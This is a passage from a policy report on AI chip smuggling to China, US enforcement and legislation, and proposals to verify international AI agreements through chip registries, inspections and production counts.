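| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one was a fugitive in March 2026 |
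| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | About 10,000 chips | Chief executive accused of running a smuggling operation; pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips not found in the first audit | Criminal investigation; no charges reported; company denies smuggling |

By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. That month a Chinese national also faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

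### Better checks by sellers, informants and more money

Grunewald observes that in most known cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Some chip companies already check customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract and audit their distributors. Grunewald and Fist doubted that these measures would reduce smuggling much, because most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. They wanted Nvidia to demand stricter checks from every company in its distribution network and BIS to confirm that the checks took place.

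Nvidia has done some of this under pressure. It stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after investigators asked for its records, and in November 2026 it announced that foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Fines might persuade sellers to look harder without being asked. BIS can fine a company without proving that it knew about a violation, but was reportedly reluctant to do so in 2025. The Departments of Commerce and Justice now report an eighteenfold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so it may be a poor guide to chip enforcement.

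Informants could name the people who moved the chips, which inspectors often cannot do. Grunewald and Fist proposed copying the rewards programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. They estimated that a single large smuggling case could bring a penalty of more than $200 million, so an informant might earn $20 million to $60 million. A scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case needs brokers, warehouse staff and shippers, any of whom could report it. But the government can share a penalty only after collecting it, and a shell company may have no money to pay, so rewards would work best against sellers with assets in the United States. Senators introduced a bipartisan bill for such a programme in April 2025.

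BIS is also short of money and people. It had $55 million for enforcement in 2024, while three reported smuggling cases from that year probably earned the smugglers about $140 million. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the bureau reportedly had two Mandarin speakers. For fiscal year 2026 the White House requested $313 million for the whole bureau, up from $191 million, and Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant it. More staff would allow more visits in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but would make little difference inside China, where BIS can barely investigate. Inspectors would also need better methods, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared for a visit that took place.

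### Legal sales and remote access

Selling chips to China legally could reduce smuggling by giving buyers another source. Some evidence for this comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits. The United States restricted it in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July. When the United States lifted the restriction that month, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI.

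The H200 licences available since January 2026 have not properly tested the idea, because Beijing has kept most of the chips out. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 280,000 chips. The licences also do not cover the B200, which the Financial Times described as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese grey market. The US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, so it now has a financial interest in them.

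Licensed sales make tracking more important. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was itself evidence that somebody had broken the rules. Now an official would need its serial number and a record of licensed shipments to tell whether it arrived legally.

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. Until November 2026 they could generally rent Nvidia chips abroad, as Megaspeed's customers did, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. The BIS rule of 19 November now requires a licence for chips that a supplier knows are meant for large-scale rentals of this kind. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

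The rule applies based on what suppliers know, so much depends on how thoroughly BIS expects them to investigate. If the rule works, it may also push some customers back to smugglers, because a company that can no longer rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia will pay more to have them in China. The rule is just over two weeks old, so it is too early to see either effect.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

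The bill lists about four kinds of mechanism, including location verification by timed signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Any one of them would satisfy the law, and Commerce would decide which to require. Commerce could choose audits, which weakens the industry's complaint that the bill would impose untested technology. The Act could therefore also become law without requiring any chip to report its location.

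Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits need not be random or made at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the criticism is sound. The sampling formula works only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly set out their replicas before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could correct this in its regulations, since the definition allows random audits. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, more than 250,000 chips could reach China during the year that Commerce has to act.

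Supporters want to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to that bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

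On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, calls his endorsement significant and says committee members want the measures in the final defense bill. Rehman expected negotiators to release the bill's final text in December. If the text keeps the House committee's wording and becomes law that month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose a mechanism.

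## Using chip records to verify an international agreement

The case for verifying an AI agreement with chip records has four steps:

1. Large AI projects need thousands of advanced chips.
2. Only a few plants can make those chips.
3. Inspectors at the plants could therefore count every new chip.
4. They could later compare each country's records with that count, and hidden chips would show up as a gap.

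The AI chip supply chain is narrow enough that chip records could plausibly help verify an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods controlled by the main nuclear export group has between 6 and 59. Counting chips at a manufacturer such as TSMC would also give a total that buyers can't influence, even if they lie about where their chips are.

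### Who would keep the records

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described how inspectors could track AI chips using methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons. Governments would declare to an international organisation the location, specifications and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make these chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage or destruction sites, or in transit between these places. Inspectors could check chips picked at random by identifier, count the chips in a server room, compare a building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody moved chips ahead of them. They could do this without reading the models or data on the chips.

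Baker goes through the ways a government might cheat and suggests a response to each:

| Way to hide chips | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Making more chips than a plant reports | Meters on the machines, records of materials bought, checks on everything leaving the plant |
| Running undeclared machines in a declared plant | Searches, comparison with the building plans |
| Building a secret plant | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
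| Removing chips from a data centre or warehouse | Random checks by identifier, cameras |
| Removing chips in transit | Cameras on the journey, checks at the destination |
| Pretending to destroy chips | Inspectors at the destruction site, or a waiting period until the chips are obsolete |

Scher and Thiergart proposed a simpler version that they thought was technically feasible in 2024. Countries would report which data centres hold AI chips, and a central regulator would keep a registry of the chips' owners and locations. Inspectors would check a random sample and, if visits were too infrequent, install cameras and guard the perimeter. They also considered chips that report their own location, but thought this was at least two years away because existing chips probably couldn't withstand a government trying to extract their keys.

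The draft US-China treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most demanding rules of these designs. A technical body would keep the register, under a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Within 120 days, countries would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including the links between chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also see the code and, under supervision, the data for medium-sized training runs.

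Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would start with the United States and its allies, probably without China. In the first phase, chips would get unique identifiers and companies would report transfers to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Belfield doesn't settle which government or body would keep the registry. Random audits would follow, from chip plants to data centres, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Later phases would add security features to the chips and deny large quantities of chips to countries that rejected the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The agreement would be easier to start than a treaty between rivals, but it wouldn't let the United States and China verify each other's compliance.

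### An illustrative balance

Whoever keeps the registry, inspectors need a second source to compare it with. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that they check it against plants' output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data from large cloud companies. The result would be a balance like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Item | Chips |
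|---|---|
| Made, according to the count at the plants | 10,000,000 |
| Declared in data centres | 8,700,000 |
| Declared in storage or transit | 800,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | 450,000 |
| Gap | 50,000 |

Suppose the count at the plants could be wrong by 1 per cent, or 100,000 chips. The real number missing could then be anything from zero to 150,000, so an honest country and a cheating one could show the same gap. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours to pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their treaty prohibits a training run. To notice 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would need to keep the error below 0.1 per cent.

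That precision may be achievable, because chips are easier to account for than uranium. Nuclear inspectors must measure powders, pellets and scrap, whereas chips can be counted and carry identifiers, so inspectors can investigate each missing one. The most likely sources of error are chips that fail testing at the plant and chips that break later. CNAS's estimate implies a 5 per cent failure rate, at which a government could hide 100,000 of 10 million chips by faking a fifth of its breakage reports. Certifying that broken chips have been destroyed is therefore as important as counting chips at the plants.

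### Chips that already exist

Even an exact count at the plants would miss chips made before the count began. For those, inspectors would have to rely on each country's opening declaration, which smuggling makes less certain. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 13 times the error in the hypothetical balance.

New chips will eventually outnumber these old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue this isn't enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They would search for the largest clusters first, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, informants and inspections. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, a load that is hard to conceal. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about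 clusters of 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but an appendix expects registration of the smallest clusters to take until the second year. For months, inspectors would be unable to tell whether an undeclared cluster was a violation or just a delay. Governments could speed up registration by buying chips from their owners, as the draft suggests. They could also promise not to punish anyone who declares smuggled chips. This would reward some smugglers, but without it the owners of those chips would have good reason to stay silent.

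A chip registry would probably depend on intelligence agencies, as nuclear inspectors often have. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The IAEA has investigated secret facilities in four countries, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies.

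### Chinese plants and TSMC's chips for Huawei

China's own production weakens the claim that a few foreign companies control the supply. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines could probably prevent covert production for years. This is persuasive for the most advanced chips, but less so for the AI chips that Chinese plants make for Huawei with older machines, because tracking the extreme ultraviolet machines would not reveal how many of those chips the plants make.

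Baker would treat Chinese plants like any others, since China would be a party to the agreement and would have to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues add that a plant without monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. Belfield's agreement has no such requirements for Chinese plants while China stays outside it. In 2024 Belfield relied on assessments that smuggling was relatively small and that a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry was years, if not decades, away. The later smuggling estimates make the first assessment hard to defend.

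A count can also go wrong at TSMC itself. Outside analysts estimate that 2 to 3 million TSMC-made dies (the pieces of silicon that become processors) ended up with Huawei despite US export controls. Another company had placed the orders. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses two dies, so these could be enough for 1 to 1.5 million accelerators if Huawei could get the memory they need.

Inspectors at TSMC could have counted these dies correctly and still recorded the wrong customer. They might not even have recognised the dies as parts of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest identifying AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but the memory is added only at packaging, so before then inspectors would have to examine the die's design. The draft treaty therefore covers memory production, packaging, testing and assembly as well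 as fabrication, so that a die missing from one stage should show up as a shortfall at the next. Belfield's rule about the last recorded holder would do little against a shell company.

### Fewer chips for the same result

The first step of the argument, that large AI projects need thousands of chips, becomes less true as developers find better methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table shows what each rate would do to a project that needs 10,000 chips today. It uses the CNAS sampling formula for a registry of 1 million chips and 90 per cent confidence:

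| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold gains | Checks per half-year | Chips needed, sixfold gains | Checks per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 229 | 10,000 | 229 |
| 1 | 3,330 | 690 | 1,670 | 1,380 |
| 2 | 1,110 | 2,070 | 280 | 8,290 |
| 3 | 370 | 6,220 | 46 | 49,700 |

Even in the last row, the 99,400 checks a year would cost around $20 million, which is manageable, at CNAS's estimate of about $200 for each extra inspection. Finding chips that were never in the registry is harder. Forty-six chips fit into six servers and draw about 32 kilowatts, so satellites and electricity records would not help find them.

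How much these efficiency gains matter depends on what the agreement limits. The 46 chips would match what 10,000 could do three years earlier, but a developer with 10,000 chips would have moved far ahead by then. An agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals might still work under those conditions. But the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is meant to keep AI below a fixed level of danger, possibly for decades. It allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s because they would need two years to reach the prohibited amount of training. If training became six times more efficient over a year, the same chips could then produce an equally capable model in about four months.

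Scher and colleagues would address this by banning research that makes training more efficient and allowing their technical body to lower the limits. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Such an agreement would be much more intrusive than one that only counts chips. Belfield concedes that the case for all these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could train models across scattered sites.

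### Knowing what the chips are doing

An inspector who finds all the chips in their declared places doesn't know whether the owner is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker's 2023 design covers only the chips themselves and leaves checking their use to a scheme such as Shavit's. Belfield would add usage reports from data centres and, later, security features in the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still run a finished model but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

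*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could begin using these three fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress. Chip records would still be necessary, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can attach a sensor to it.

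### Whether rivals would share a registry

Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a registry run by the other's government. A list of data centres would be useful to spies and, in a war, to anyone choosing targets. Baker points out that states have accepted similar risks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips into known sites would make them easier to disable if a country broke the treaty. That might deter cheating, but it would also give a government that feared attack a reason to refuse. Their draft lets the United States and China verify compliance separately, alongside the technical body, so that each keeps some control.

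Taiwan is a further difficulty, because TSMC's main plants are there and China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Tracking features inside the chips also raise fears of backdoors, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to track or disable a chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Scher and Thiergart recognise that each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the security hardware. Physical inspections avoid relying on the chip, and Baker and colleagues propose separate monitoring devices that both sides would vet. Neither approach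 is ready for use on millions of chips. Inspections on that scale need access that no government has granted, and the monitoring devices still need development.

There is also disagreement about whether export controls make an agreement more likely. Scher and Thiergart argue that the controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to agree. Belfield sees the promise of access to chips as a reason to join, but accepts that the controls also encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and independent production, all of which make a registry less useful. An offer of more American chips may not appeal much to the Chinese government, which kept out most of the licensed H200s.

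The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend this dispute to the machines that make chips. According to *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on exporting and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they hadn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to the allies' equipment. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

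The bill could both help and hinder verification. It would slow the growth of Chinese production, leaving fewer chips to count, but it would also give China more reason to build its own machines. A ban on servicing could also remove a source of information that Baker's inspectors would want, because engineers who maintain a machine know where it is and have some idea of how heavily the plant uses it.

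The MATCH Act is also straining US relations with the Netherlands, whose cooperation any registry of chipmaking machines would need. Congress is negotiating whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that if the act passes, the Netherlands will ask the US administration not to enforce it. The European Commission and several large EU countries support the Dutch position, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress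 to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).
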